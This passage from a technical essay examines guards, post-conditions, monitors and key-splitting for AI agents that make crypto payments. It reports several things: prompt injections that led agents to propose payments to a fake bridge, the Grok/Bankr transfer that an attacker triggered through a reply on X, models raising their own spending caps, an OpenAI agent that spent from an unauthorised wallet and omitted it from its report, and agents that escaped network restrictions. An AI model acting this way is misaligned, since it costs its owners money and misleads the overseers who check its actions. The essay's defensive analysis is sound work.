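*Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) evaluates a research detector, not a commercial scanner. It reports high accuracy on transactions that the researchers had already labelled. When the detector looked for transactions that trick victims into granting approvals, most of its false alarms came from people who had approved their own addresses. The study's measure of missed thefts is weaker because the researchers searched for them among addresses that the website Etherscan had already labelled as phishing, so they could not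 find thefts by people nobody had reported. Neither study provides an error rate for the Blockaid scanner in MetaMask's agent wallet.

Some research systems try to estimate how reliable each simulation is. *TxT* (2023) lets a user run several transactions on a copy of Ethereum's current state and see the resulting balances in an ordinary wallet. It also checks whether the transactions would follow exactly the same path on the real network. A guard could use such a test to reject simulations likely to be misleading.

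*OMNIINTENT* (2026) proposes simulating a transaction under many possible versions of the next block. Its checker collects the transactions waiting on the network, sorts them by the fee they offer and predicts which will fit into the block. It then groups those that could affect the user's transaction, varies the conditions at random and simulates each version. The system executes the transaction if it succeeds in most versions and otherwise warns the user. The prediction can miss transactions that traders send privately or at the last moment. A transaction also counts as successful if it merely completes within the user's limits, so a swap with no minimum price could succeed in every version and still lose most of its value.

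## Conditions enforced while the transaction executes

State drift is a change in a blockchain's state after a guard checks a transaction but before the network executes it. When the company's agent swaps 10,000 USDC, the simulation may correctly show a return of 3.988 WETH, but the swap may return much less a few seconds later.

The price can move because someone else trades on the same exchange first. The exchange's owner can upgrade its contract, and the new code may take the 10,000 USDC and return nothing. A token's owner can also change the fee that the token deducts from each transfer. Suppose the company pays supplier A 1,200 units of a token that has no fee at the time of the check. If the owner raises the fee to 30% before the payment executes, A receives only 840. Even the contract for USDT, a major stablecoin, contains code for such a fee, with the rate and the maximum both initially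 at zero, according to the copy on the website of Alchemy, a company that makes tools for blockchain developers.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft that relied on state drift. A fraudulent website invited the victim to claim some ether, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount arriving. The thieves then changed the data stored in their contract. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction took 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.

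Scam Sniffer, which makes software for detecting such websites, recommends that wallets refresh the simulation before important operations. That would probably have prevented this theft, because the contract had already changed when the victim signed. But a thief can also change the contract after the victim signs and before the transaction is included in a block. A condition that the network or the wallet tests during execution protects against this later change.

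### A minimum output for a swap

Most swaps already include one such condition. The user sets a minimum output, and the swap reverts if it would return less. Uniswap, a large exchange built from smart contracts, describes two related settings in its documentation page *Swaps*. A user who wants an exact amount of WETH can set a maximum input instead, and either kind of swap can have a deadline after which it fails.

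If the company accepts 1% less than the simulated 3.988 WETH, its minimum is 3.948 WETH. Other traders can often see a pending swap and exploit it with a sandwich attack. A trader buys WETH just before the agent does, which raises the price, and sells it just after the agent has bought at the higher price. The minimum limits the company's loss from this attack to about 0.04 WETH, or $100. If the minimum were zero, the exchange would complete the swap at almost any price.

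A minimum output does not protect an agent from a bad quote. A large trade moves the price against itself, an effect called price impact, which the quote already includes. Slippage is any further price change between the quote and execution. In an example from Raydium's *Slippage and price impact*, price impact makes the quote 1% worse than the market price, and another trade then makes the result 0.2% worse. A minimum set 1% below the quote limits only the slippage.

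The agent also usually chooses the minimum, so an injected instruction can make it choose zero. A guard can check the minimum in the call data, but the exchange's code enforces it, and a fraudulent exchange can leave that code out. The minimum covers only the WETH from this swap, so it would not stop the hidden approval in the earlier example.

### Conditions on the whole transaction

A post-condition extends the idea to any outcome. It is a requirement that the network or the wallet tests during execution, and the whole transaction reverts if the requirement is not met. The company could require that its WETH balance rises by at least 3.948, that its USDC balance falls by no more than 10,000 and that no new address gains an approval. If any of these conditions fails, the company keeps its USDC and loses only the network fee.

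Safe wallets support such tests. According to Safe Foundation, the contract that owners can attach to block delegated calls can also check the wallet's final state after a transaction runs. *Guard Manager*, Meissner's source code for this feature, passes the full transaction to the check that runs beforehand, but gives the later check only a hash of the transaction and whether it succeeded. To test the swap, the contract would have to record the WETH balance in the first check and read it again in the second. It would also need the amount this swap should bring in, 3.948 WETH. A permanent rule, such as a ban on changing owners, is easier to enforce this way because it is the same for every transaction.

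MetaMask's delegations can also include tests that run after an action or after a whole batch of actions, and a failed test cancels everything. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that these tests do not guarantee the final state. For example, if a test checks the balance after the first of two actions, the second action can still change it. The company should therefore put its final balance test after the whole batch.

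On the Stacks blockchain, post-conditions are part of the signed transaction, and the network enforces them. Stacks' *Overview* gives the example of a user who wants to donate 5 STX, the blockchain's currency, to a contract that tries to take 100. The transaction aborts because it includes a condition that the user sends exactly 5. The contract cannot alter the condition because the user has signed it.

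Stacks has three modes for transfers that no condition mentions. Deny mode, the default, rejects all of them, and allow mode permits them. Originator mode rejects them only if the assets leave the signer's account. Originator mode suits a swap that passes through several contracts, because the company can limit what it pays without listing every transfer between the contracts.

These conditions cover only what each account sends. Hiro's *Post conditions* points out that they cannot guarantee that anyone receives a token. In a Stacks version of the company's swap, a condition that the wallet sends at most 10,000 USDC would hold even if the wallet received nothing. The company could add a condition that the exchange sends at least 3.948 WETH, but the exchange could still send the WETH to someone else.

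Ethereum has no equivalent built into the network. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), which is still a draft, proposes one. A transaction would end with one or more assertions, pieces of code that can read every balance, storage slot and contract that the transaction has changed. If an assertion failed, the network would undo the transaction's actions but still charge the fee. Otherwise, anyone could make the network do large amounts of work for free by sending transactions designed to fail.

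Forshtat and colleagues also warn about mistakes that can be made with other post-conditions. One is taking the reference value from data the transaction can change. Suppose the company requires WETH worth at least $9,800 at the exchange's current price. A malicious transaction could first push up that price and then return too little WETH. Requiring 3.948 WETH, an amount fixed at signing, avoids this. A post-condition also applies only to its own transaction, so it does not limit earlier approvals or check whether money sent to another blockchain arrives there later.

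### Deriving the conditions automatically

Someone still has to choose the right conditions for each transaction, and the agent is a poor choice because it may be the one under attack. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a guard that derives them from a simulation and the owner's policy. It works as follows:

1. The guard simulates the transaction and lists its effects on the wallet.
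2. It refuses if the simulation fails or breaks a structural rule. These rules forbid sending value to ordinary accounts outside the payee list, leaving an approval with an untrusted address, giving away a contract that the wallet owns, and moving tokens that have no listed price.
3. It checks whether the simulated loss stays within the policy at every price in a small band around the market price.
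4. It turns the simulated effects into bounds. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, must receive at least 99% of what it received there, and may not lose any other tracked asset.
5. It tries to prove that every outcome within these bounds satisfies the policy. If the proof fails, it tries again with no 1% tolerance, and refuses if that fails too.
6. It signs a call to the wallet that contains both the transaction and the bounds.
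7. The wallet records its balances, runs the transaction, tests the bounds and reverts everything if one of them fails.

The bounds also cover payments, approvals and ownership. If the simulation shows supplier A receiving 1,200 USDC, A must receive at least that much in the real transaction. Approvals may not exceed their simulated amounts, and contracts that the wallet owns must keep the same owner.

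Steps 3 and 5 use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions or proves that there are none. The guard uses it to search for prices and an outcome that would break the policy. If the solver finds some, the guard can give them to the agent or a person as the reason for refusing.

### How the guard measures a loss

The policy has to permit the ordinary cost of trading without permitting the agent to give money away. For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, πₐ the amount that reached approved payees as payment, and pₐ the price. Ghosh defines the unexplained loss as

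L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

This is the value that left the wallet, minus the value that came in, minus legitimate payments. The total value that left for reasons other than payment is

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

The guard allows the transaction if L ≤ sV + f, where *s* is a percentage and *f* a small fixed allowance. The loss must also be within the session's remaining budget. In Ghosh's tests, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25, the budget was $5,000 and prices could be 0.5% above or below the market.

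The 1,200 USDC payment to supplier A accounts for all the money that left, so both L and V are zero. The loss limit therefore does not restrict payments to listed payees, and the guard needs a separate cap for each payee.

In the worst case for the swap, USDC, which the company gives up, is worth $1.005, and WETH, which it receives, is worth $2,487.50. V is then $10,050, and the policy allows a loss of 3% of V plus $25, which comes to $326.50.

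| Outcome | WETH received | Worst-case loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 3.988 | $130 | Allowed |
| 1% less than simulated | 3.948 | $229 | Allowed |
| Large price change before execution | 3.5 | $1,344 | The wallet reverts the swap |

Testing the second row is enough to prove that the bounds are safe, because receiving more WETH or spending less USDC can only improve the result. No outcome within the bounds is worse than 3.948 WETH. Ghosh acknowledges that ordinary code could do this calculation without a solver. The solver would be more useful for complicated policies, such as one that also sets a minimum for the company's total stablecoin holdings.

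Sometimes the 1% tolerance would permit a larger loss than the policy allows. If the simulation had returned only 3.92 WETH, the worst-case loss would be $299, which is acceptable, but receiving 1% less would raise it to $397, which is too much. The guard would then require the full 3.92 WETH, and the swap would fail after even a tiny price move against the company.

### What the guarantee assumes

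Ghosh's theorem states that if the solver's proof succeeds and the transaction completes with its bounds, the result satisfies the loss policy at every price in the band. It also states that approved payees have received their money and that the checked approvals and owners are correct. This holds whatever others did on the blockchain after the simulation, because the wallet tests the result in the same transaction that moves the money. The theorem depends on several assumptions.

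| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot sign without the guard | The agent sends a transaction with no bounds |
| The wallet contract tests the bounds correctly | A swap that returns 3.5 WETH goes through |
| Token contracts report balances truthfully | The wallet counts tokens that it does not have |
| The true price is within the band | The loss is larger than the guard calculated |
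| The policy matches what the owner wants | The guard correctly enforces the wrong limit |

The price assumption may be the hardest to satisfy in a volatile market, because the bounds are set in token amounts, not their value at execution. Suppose the price of WETH falls by 5% while the swap is waiting. An honest exchange would now return about 4.198 WETH for 10,000 USDC, but the wallet would still accept 3.948. A sandwich attacker could keep most of that difference, which is worth about $590. A short deadline would reduce this risk, but the exchange would have to provide it, because the wallet function that Ghosh describes takes only the transaction and its bounds.

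Like ordinary simulation, the guarantee has gaps for signed messages, such as permits, and for assets that the guard does not track. The guard checks some effects only in simulation, such as ether that another contract sends to someone else.

### A test with 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the method on a local copy of Ethereum's software with simple exchanges and a wallet holding about $1.85 million in test assets. The test included 14 types of attack and 12 types of honest task, with ten variants of each. An attack counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, it would have moved more than $1 to the attacker, destroyed more than $1, or changed the owner of the wallet's vault. This measure does not depend on the guard's policy, so it avoids the main weakness of the APort Vault experiment.

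| Defence | Harm prevented | Honest tasks passed | Total loss to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and loss policy only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full method without checks on payees' receipts | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full method | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Fifty of the 140 harmful scenarios involved state drift, and simulation alone failed in all of them. The next table shows how many attacks of each type the defences prevented.

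| Change before execution | Simulation only | Allowlist | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader sandwiched a swap | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An exchange's owner upgraded its contract | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A token's owner raised its fee before a sale | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A token's owner raised its fee before a payment | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A trader read the bounds and moved the price as far as they allowed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

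In the first four rows, the full method worked by reverting the transaction. The allowlist stopped the upgrade attacks only because the exchange was not on it.

The bounds are visible in the pending transaction, so an attacker can try to take as much as the bounds allow. In the last row, the swaps went ahead and the attacker found no way to profit. Without a guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 in each case. Ghosh attributes the attacker's failure partly to the exchange's 0.3% fee, which the attacker had to pay twice, and to the size of the trades. Under other conditions, an attacker could take up to about 1% of the output, so the tolerance should be no larger than the company needs.

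An earlier version of the guard was vulnerable to the fee attack on payments because it counted the amount in the call data as paid, even if the token's owner had taken part of it as a fee. After an independent audit found the error, Ghosh added the test on what the payee receives. Without that test, all ten attacks succeeded and the attacker collected 30% to 90% of each payment. Checking the wallet's own balance could not detect the attacks, because it fell by exactly the expected amount.

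### How far the results apply

The full method's advantage over simulation with the loss policy comes entirely from the drift cases. On the other 90 harmful scenarios, each prevented 81. The advantage would be large, as in this test, if a third of real attacks involved drift, but it would almost disappear if drift were very rare. Scam Sniffer's case shows that attackers exploit drift, but not how often. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution, and identifies measuring this as the most valuable next study.

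One independent researcher, Ghosh, designed both the method and the attacks. Ghosh reports a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 97% for the prevention rate, but calculated it by treating the ten variants of each attack as separate tests. The variants differ mainly in the amounts of money involved, so the experiment has closer to 14 independent cases than 140. A second run gave identical results in all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence, which shows that the code is deterministic but not that the method would work elsewhere. Ghosh did not replay real thefts or test attacks written by people who had not seen the guard.

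The drift results should hold beyond the attacks tested, because a check on the wallet's final balance catches a bad balance whatever the cause, including an upgrade that nobody anticipated. It is unclear how well the method would handle real exchanges, tokens that behave strangely and sudden changes in market prices.

### Slow losses and refused trades

All nine failures of the full method came from an attack that spread its theft over many swaps. An exchange controlled by the attacker gave slightly bad prices in 20 to 30 swaps, each losing about 1.8%. Each loss was within the policy, so only the session budget stopped the swaps. By then the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. In the tenth variant of the attack, the guard refused the first swap because its loss was too large. A new session has a new budget, so an attacker who can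 wait could start again.

The same budget can stop honest trading, because exchange fees count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Four of the other 17 would have failed anyway because they tried to withdraw more from the vault than it held, so the guard refused 13 of 196 valid transactions, or 6.6%. The budget caused nine of these refusals, running out in three sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. A busy trading agent would need a budget that grows with the amount it trades.

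The guard also refused large trades because of price uncertainty. In the main test, the three honest tasks it refused were all swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 that cost 2.2% to 2.6%. These costs were below the 3% limit at market prices, but the price band adds about one percentage point to the worst-case loss, so a large swap passes only if it costs about 2% or less. A narrower band would permit more trades but make the price assumption more likely to fail.

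Stale prices make this worse. The long sessions included simulated traders who returned exchange prices to the market level after each transaction. Without these traders, exchange prices moved away from the guard's fixed prices, and only 155 of the 200 transactions passed.

The checks raised the median transaction's use of gas, Ethereum's unit for charging for computation, from 89,900 to 131,000. With ether at $2,500, the extra 41,100 units cost about $0.10 at a low fee of 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit and about $3 at a high fee of 30 gwei. This is acceptable for a 10,000 USDC swap but expensive for an agent that makes many one-dollar payments. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide when using a node on the same computer, and would take longer with a distant node.

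A reverted transaction still costs a fee and leaves the task undone. An attacker who keeps moving the price can therefore waste the company's money and delay its trades, but can't steal more than the bounds allow.

### A clean simulation can mislead a reviewer

Ghosh also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. Ghosh gave the model the user's task and the decoded calls, and in a second version added the simulated effects. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks in each version, compared with 93.3% for the full method on the same scenarios.

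The simulation helped the model catch some attacks but made it miss others. With it, the model caught all five fake exchanges instead of one, and the share of honest tasks that passed rose from 85% to 98%. But when the exchange's owner upgraded the contract after the simulation had run, the model approved the attack in all five cases, up from two without the simulation. The simulation had shown a normal swap, which made the model more confident.

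Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a difference of three could be partly due to chance. The mechanism is plausible, though, and could also affect people who review a clean preview. A preview should therefore state when the simulation ran and which conditions the wallet will enforce at execution.

The model had one advantage over the guard, which was that it detected when a large swap had no minimum output and refused all five sandwich cases before any attack happened. It also refused all five harmless swaps with the same flaw, although it accepted four of them once it was given the simulation. The guard can let such swaps through because it adds its own minimum.

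In a smaller test, two Claude models acted as agents on ten tasks each, six of which contained injected instructions. Both ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed sending money to a fake bridge, a service that claims to move assets to another blockchain. The guard blocked the transfers because nothing of value came back. It would block a genuine bridge for the same reason, so an owner who wants to use one must add an exception to the rules.

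### Holding a payment before it leaves

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine, where every change to the user's files and every network request must pass through a monitor. The monitor releases actions that fit its rules, refuses forbidden ones and can hold uncertain ones while the agent continues working. It keeps file changes in a temporary copy. It also delays requests that would change something on another system, such as a payment, and gives the agent a stand-in result in the meantime.

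For a payment, the rules check where the recipient's address came from. If the address matches one in a trusted supplier file, the monitor can release the payment. If it appears only in an invoice, the monitor holds the request, and a language model or a person decides later, using the agent's subsequent actions as further evidence. If the agent then reads a message from supplier A saying that its address has not changed, the reviewer can reject the payment before any money moves.

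The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time, so a second payment forces a decision on the first. Some requests cannot wait at all because the agent needs a real answer, such as how much WETH it received, and cannot continue sensibly with a made-up one.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and no attack on the banking tasks succeeded. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues set Kairos to refuse every uncertain action instead of holding it for review, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. In a separate test with a weaker agent, an attacker rewrote the injections after each failure, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The remaining successful attacks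 came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, much as an employee might tell an agent to pay an invoice.

These tests used simulated tools, so they did not show how well the monitor would hold a real payment. Kairos decides before the request is sent and does not check the outcome afterwards. It could stop a payment to a thief, but it would not notice if an exchange changed its contract a second after Kairos released a swap. Holding a swap for review makes drift more likely because the price has longer to move. A company that wanted both protections should finish the review first, then simulate the swap again and sign it with fresh post-conditions.

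## Keeping the checks outside the agent's control

These checks work only if the agent cannot bypass them, for example by finding the signing key in a file and signing a payment without going through the guard.

A guard is independent of the agent if four things are true:

- Every payment passes through the guard, including retries and payments from scripts that the agent writes.
- The agent cannot produce a valid signature alone.
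- The agent cannot change the rules or approve a change to them.
- The company can find out what the agent paid without relying on the agent's own account.

A guard that meets only some of these conditions may offer little protection. For example, a signing service can check every payment correctly and still let the agent send away the whole balance if the agent can raise its own limit first.

### Treating the model as untrusted

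*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at three universities and at companies including Google and Nvidia, argues that designers should make no assumptions about how a model will behave. Operating systems already treat programs this way, checking each request to open a protected file or use the network, whatever the program's purpose. The component that allows or refuses requests is called a reference monitor. For payments, the guard is the reference monitor. Security also depends on the rules and on whatever holds the key, but it should not depend on the model.

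The argument for keeping checks outside the agent is that a language model receives the company's instructions and the text of an invoice as a single stream, and nothing inside the model reliably keeps the two apart. Training and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. A second model acting as a judge has the same weakness, whereas a fixed rule outside the model blocks a forbidden payment regardless of why the agent attempted it.

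Fixed rules are also easier to improve safely. If the company lowers its cap from 2,000 USDC to 1,500, every payment that the old cap blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before.

The paper reviews eleven real attacks on agents and identifies the security principles each violated. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had missed a common network command. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to leak secrets such as access keys with that command. The review is retrospective, and the researchers did not test whether their proposed defences would have stopped the attacks. All eleven attacks involved improper flows of information, so they are weaker evidence about payments.

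A common objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will also break the guard. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example. OpenAI had restricted their direct network access, but a shared service that supplied software packages could make outside requests for them. The agents used it to reach the internet and to communicate with each other. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this was a failure to check every route, and it does not prove that containment cannot work. That is a fair reply, but almost any escape looks afterwards like a route someone should have checked. The paper also concedes that large, general-purpose services are hard to secure. Payments are an easier case because a signing service has one narrow job and its developers can keep the code small.

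An agent's task can change with every conversation, so nobody can write all its rules in advance. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context, and there is no reliable way yet to translate it into code. Rules on recipients, tokens and amounts are much easier to define.

### What an attacker must compromise

The company could put its guard in four places. They differ mainly in what an attacker has to compromise to send money out in violation of the rules.

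| Arrangement | Where the key is | What an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the agent's own process | On the agent's computer | The agent's computer |
| Signing service with split keys | Divided between two holders | Both holders, or an account that can change the rules |
| Secure enclave | Inside isolated hardware | The enclave's hardware or code, or an account that can change the rules |
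| Smart-contract wallet | The agent has a limited key, and the owners keep theirs elsewhere | Enough owner keys to change the rules, or a bug in the contract |

A check in the agent's own process is the easiest to install and the weakest. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, point out that an approval in such a system is only a signal from other code on the same computer. An agent that can run commands there may be able to send the signal itself or change the check's settings. Such a check still catches ordinary mistakes, such as an extra zero, but the company should not rely on it against an attacker.

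With split keys, no single computer needs to hold the whole key. In a simplified version, the private key is *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where the company's software holds *x*₁ and the signing service holds *x*₂. Some signature schemes compute *s* = *k* + *ex*, where *e* is a number derived partly from the transaction and *k* is a new random number. Each holder chooses its own random number and computes its part:

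*s*₁ = *k*₁ + *ex*₁ and *s*₂ = *k*₂ + *ex*₂

The sum is (*k*₁ + *k*₂) + *e*(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is a valid signature, and neither holder learns the other's share. Ethereum's usual scheme needs a more complicated joint calculation, but the result also looks like an ordinary signature.

Circle's wallet for agents splits the signing key into two shares and requires both for every signature. Circle says the agent never sees either share and that Circle cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. Splitting the key protects it from theft but does not prevent bad payments from being signed, so at least one holder of a share must check the exact transaction against the rules before signing.

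Every signature must also require the guard's share. If the company creates three shares and requires any two, so that it can still sign after losing one, the two holders other than the guard can sign together and bypass the rules.

An enclave, such as the one Turnkey uses, keeps the whole key in one place. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code in the enclave, so customers can check that it is the version they expect. Privy's *Post mortem on August 6th, 2026 Metabase security incident* (2026) illustrates why separation is useful. It reports that a breach at Metabase, which Privy used for analytics and customer support, did not affect Privy's wallets, which run on separate, verifiable hardware. This is the company's own account, and the breach did not test the hardware itself.

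A smart-contract wallet can limit the agent to a session key. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code for smart contracts, describes an account on the Stellar blockchain with two rules. The treasury rule requires three of five signers and has a daily cap. The other rule lets one key make small transfers for a limited time. An agent with only that key cannot use the treasury rule, and neither can someone who steals it.

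### The two Bankr incidents

Bankr is a service that makes trades and transfers in response to messages, including posts on X. In May 2026 it had two incidents that later reports sometimes treat as one.

The earlier one involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an attacker sent this wallet a membership token, which activated Bankr's full transfer functions. The attacker then posted a reply that led Grok to issue a transfer instruction. Bankr signed a transfer to the attacker of three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time.

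Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. The wallet therefore had no owner to set a recipient list or a cap. If BeInCrypto's account of the gift is right, a stranger could also widen the agent's permissions without anyone's consent. Receiving a token should not expand what a wallet is allowed to do.

Grok had no signing key, so the transfer passed through a separate service, but that service accepted Grok's message as sufficient authority. An earlier version of Bankr's software had ignored replies from Grok for this reason. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the software, much as Knight Capital moved its order counter without retesting the old code. After every change, developers should test a guard by sending forbidden payments and confirming that it refuses them.

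Bankr restored the block in a stricter form. It also added optional limits on which internet addresses can use an account, restricted access keys, and a setting that stops replies on X from triggering actions. Bankr reported that about 80% of the money had come back. A group representing DRB holders said that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had identified him.

The later incident is much less clear. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and it temporarily locked its systems and promised to reimburse the losses. The news site The Merkle estimated the losses at $170,000 or more. It attributed the breach to trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, citing Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security company SlowMist. But Yu wrote that this explanation came from a reply by the bot, which is poor evidence of how a breach happened.

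Bankr's announcement gave no cause. The Merkle may have confused the incident with the Grok transfer, which its description closely resembles. It also calls the 14 wallets internal to the platform, while Yu's post says they belonged to users.

Which defence would have worked depends on the cause of the theft. If a message from one AI system led another to sign, ignoring such messages might have prevented the theft. If the attacker had gained access to Bankr's systems, only a limit that those systems could not change would have helped. The Grok transfer is therefore better evidence about permissions than the breach of the 14 wallets.

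### Approvals that an agent can give itself

An agent can also widen its own permissions. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once when they could reach the approval channel (Breckenridge and colleagues). After the researchers reported this to Circle, the company added a warning to its agent wallet's instructions. Circle advises users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives their one-time codes, and to enter the codes themselves. Splitting the key does not help, because anyone who can read that mailbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending rules.

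The advice is sensible, but it leaves the user to keep the agent away from the mailbox. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that this kind of approval cannot be secure if all communication between the user and the payment service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can read everything the user receives, work out what the user would send to approve a request, and send it itself. A password does not help, because the agent can read it once the user types it into that computer.

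The person therefore needs a separate device that the agent does not control. In the researchers' model, a secure system is possible exactly when both of these conditions hold:

1. The device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can give the device an approval the agent cannot forge.
2. The service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service a message the agent cannot forge.

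Many familiar devices fail this test.

| Approval method | Secure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | No | The agent may be able to read and enter the code |
| Security key with a button but no screen | No | The agent's computer decides which payment the button approves |
| Ordinary phone app for approving requests | No | The service cannot verify that the real app created the key |
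| Hardware wallet with its own screen and buttons | Yes, with a purpose-built app | The person sees and approves the payment on the device |

The researchers also built Countersign, a phone app that passes the test. It displays the payment, requires a physical or biometric approval, and signs with a key that cannot leave the phone's secure hardware. An employee who gets tired of approving payments therefore can't copy the key to the agent. If they could, the service would be unable to distinguish the employee's approvals from the agent's.

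These results hold only if the payment service is honest. On an iPhone, they also require that nobody has tampered with the operating system, which the service cannot check. The proof does not cover an employee who presses the button without reading the screen.

### Other keys and the agent's own account

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model working on an Ethereum test network spent test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The model's final report omitted the spending, which OpenAI discovered in an audit about three months later.

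A guard can block only the payments that go through it. If the company's agent finds an old wallet key in a shared folder, or someone gives it a company card, it can make payments that bypass the guard. The company therefore has to find every key and payment login that the agent could reach, then remove it or put it behind the guard. Restricting the agent's network access also helps, because a payment signed with a stray key still has to reach a blockchain.

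For the same reason, the company should not use the agent's final report as its record of spending. The blockchain records the recipient and amount of each payment, whatever the agent reports. The signing service can also log every request it receives, including the ones it refuses. Neither record shows which invoice a payment was for, so someone still has to match payments to the company's purchase records.

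Hua and colleagues' compensation system records everything else the agent did in a form that is difficult to alter later. After each tool call, the software running the agent computes a hash of the whole record so far, signs it and sends it to the user. From time to time it also puts a hash on a blockchain. If someone edits an earlier entry, the record no longer matches the hash. A provider that fails to produce a matching record within three days of a claim loses the claim.

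The method protects a record only after the software has made it. Hua and colleagues assume that the agent cannot modify that software or fabricate a user's approval. If the software runs where the agent can change it, the signatures may protect a false record.

### What independence costs

An outage at the guard stops legitimate payments, and with a two-part key, an outage at either holder stops them. Letting the agent sign alone during an outage would be dangerous, because an attacker could cause one to get around the rules. A better fallback for urgent bills is a small wallet that only an employee can use.

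A key service can also expose many customers at once. In November 2026, a flaw at Web3Auth exposed the private keys of some people who had opened a Keplr wallet with a Google or Apple login, according to The Block's *Web3Auth says it frontran hackers by moving $5.6 million* (2026). A co-founder of Keplr estimated that the flaw affected about 20% of those accounts. Web3Auth paused the service that creates wallets this way, then used the attacker's method to move money out of vulnerable wallets before the attacker reached them. It held about $5.6 million when The Block reported the incident. The flaw did not affect people whose wallets used a recovery phrase or hardware device, though they had to protect their keys themselves.

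Moving authority from the agent to people also makes those people more attractive targets. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* describes an attack on a blockchain project whose wallets required signatures from several owners. Backups of seven keys were on one developer's computer, including three owner keys for a wallet on Ethereum and three for another on BNB Smart Chain. Malware on that computer gave the attacker control of the project's systems on both blockchains. Requiring several signatures added little protection because the attacker could produce them all from one computer.

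The company should therefore keep its administrators' keys on different devices and never back them up together. In a review of the Bybit theft, Privy also recommends that signers use different wallet hardware and software, so that one flaw does not affect them all, and suggests restricting signers to known addresses. An administrator who only needs to add suppliers should not be able to transfer the balance.

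According to Breckenridge and colleagues, some banks cannot tell authorised agents from rogue ones, so they have begun to block customers' agents completely or limit them to reading account information. This keeps the money safe, but it removes most of the reason to use an agent for payments. The company's agent could still match invoices to orders, but an employee would have to make each payment.

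Rule changes also take longer when the agent cannot make them. If supplier B changes its bank or wallet on a Friday evening, the payment may have to wait until a second administrator returns on Monday. An urgent trade may no longer be worth making by the time someone raises the limit.

The company can avoid some of this delay by treating changes that tighten limits differently from changes that loosen them, as Guardrail does for delegated calls. One administrator could lower a cap or suspend the agent immediately, while raising a cap or adding a recipient would require two people and a waiting period.

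## Harmful payments that satisfy every rule

A guard that the agent cannot bypass still enforces only the rules its owner wrote. An in-policy loss is harm done by transactions that each satisfy every rule. One example is Ghosh's slow drain, in which each swap lost an acceptable amount, but paying a single ordinary invoice can also cause an in-policy loss.

### An invoice for goods nobody ordered

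Supplier A sends the company a 1,200 USDC invoice for 40 office chairs. Nobody at the company ordered chairs. A may have made a billing mistake, or someone at A may be inflating its sales. The agent reads the invoice, finds A's address in the supplier file and proposes the payment.

| Check | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A's usual address | Pass |
| Limits | 1,200 USDC, against a cap of 2,000 | Pass |
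| Simulation | The balance falls by 1,200 USDC and nobody gains an approval | Pass |
| Post-conditions | A receives the full 1,200 USDC | Pass |

Stricter rules on the same data would not help. Suppose the company really had ordered the chairs. The agent would then propose the same payment, with the same recipient, amount and effects. The guard's decision depends only on the transaction, its simulated effects and the wallet's payment history. If these are the same in both cases, the guard must either approve both payments or refuse both. To tell them apart, it needs another input, such as a record of what the company ordered and received.

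Accounts departments already compare invoices with purchase orders and delivery notes, a procedure called three-way matching. A check at the tool call could do this automatically and would refuse to pay for the chairs. The agent must not be allowed to create orders or confirm deliveries, or it could write the record it needs. Many payments, such as legal bills and asset trades, also have no order to match. And a match shows only that somebody ordered the goods, not that the company needed them.

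### What the user signs in Google's payment protocol

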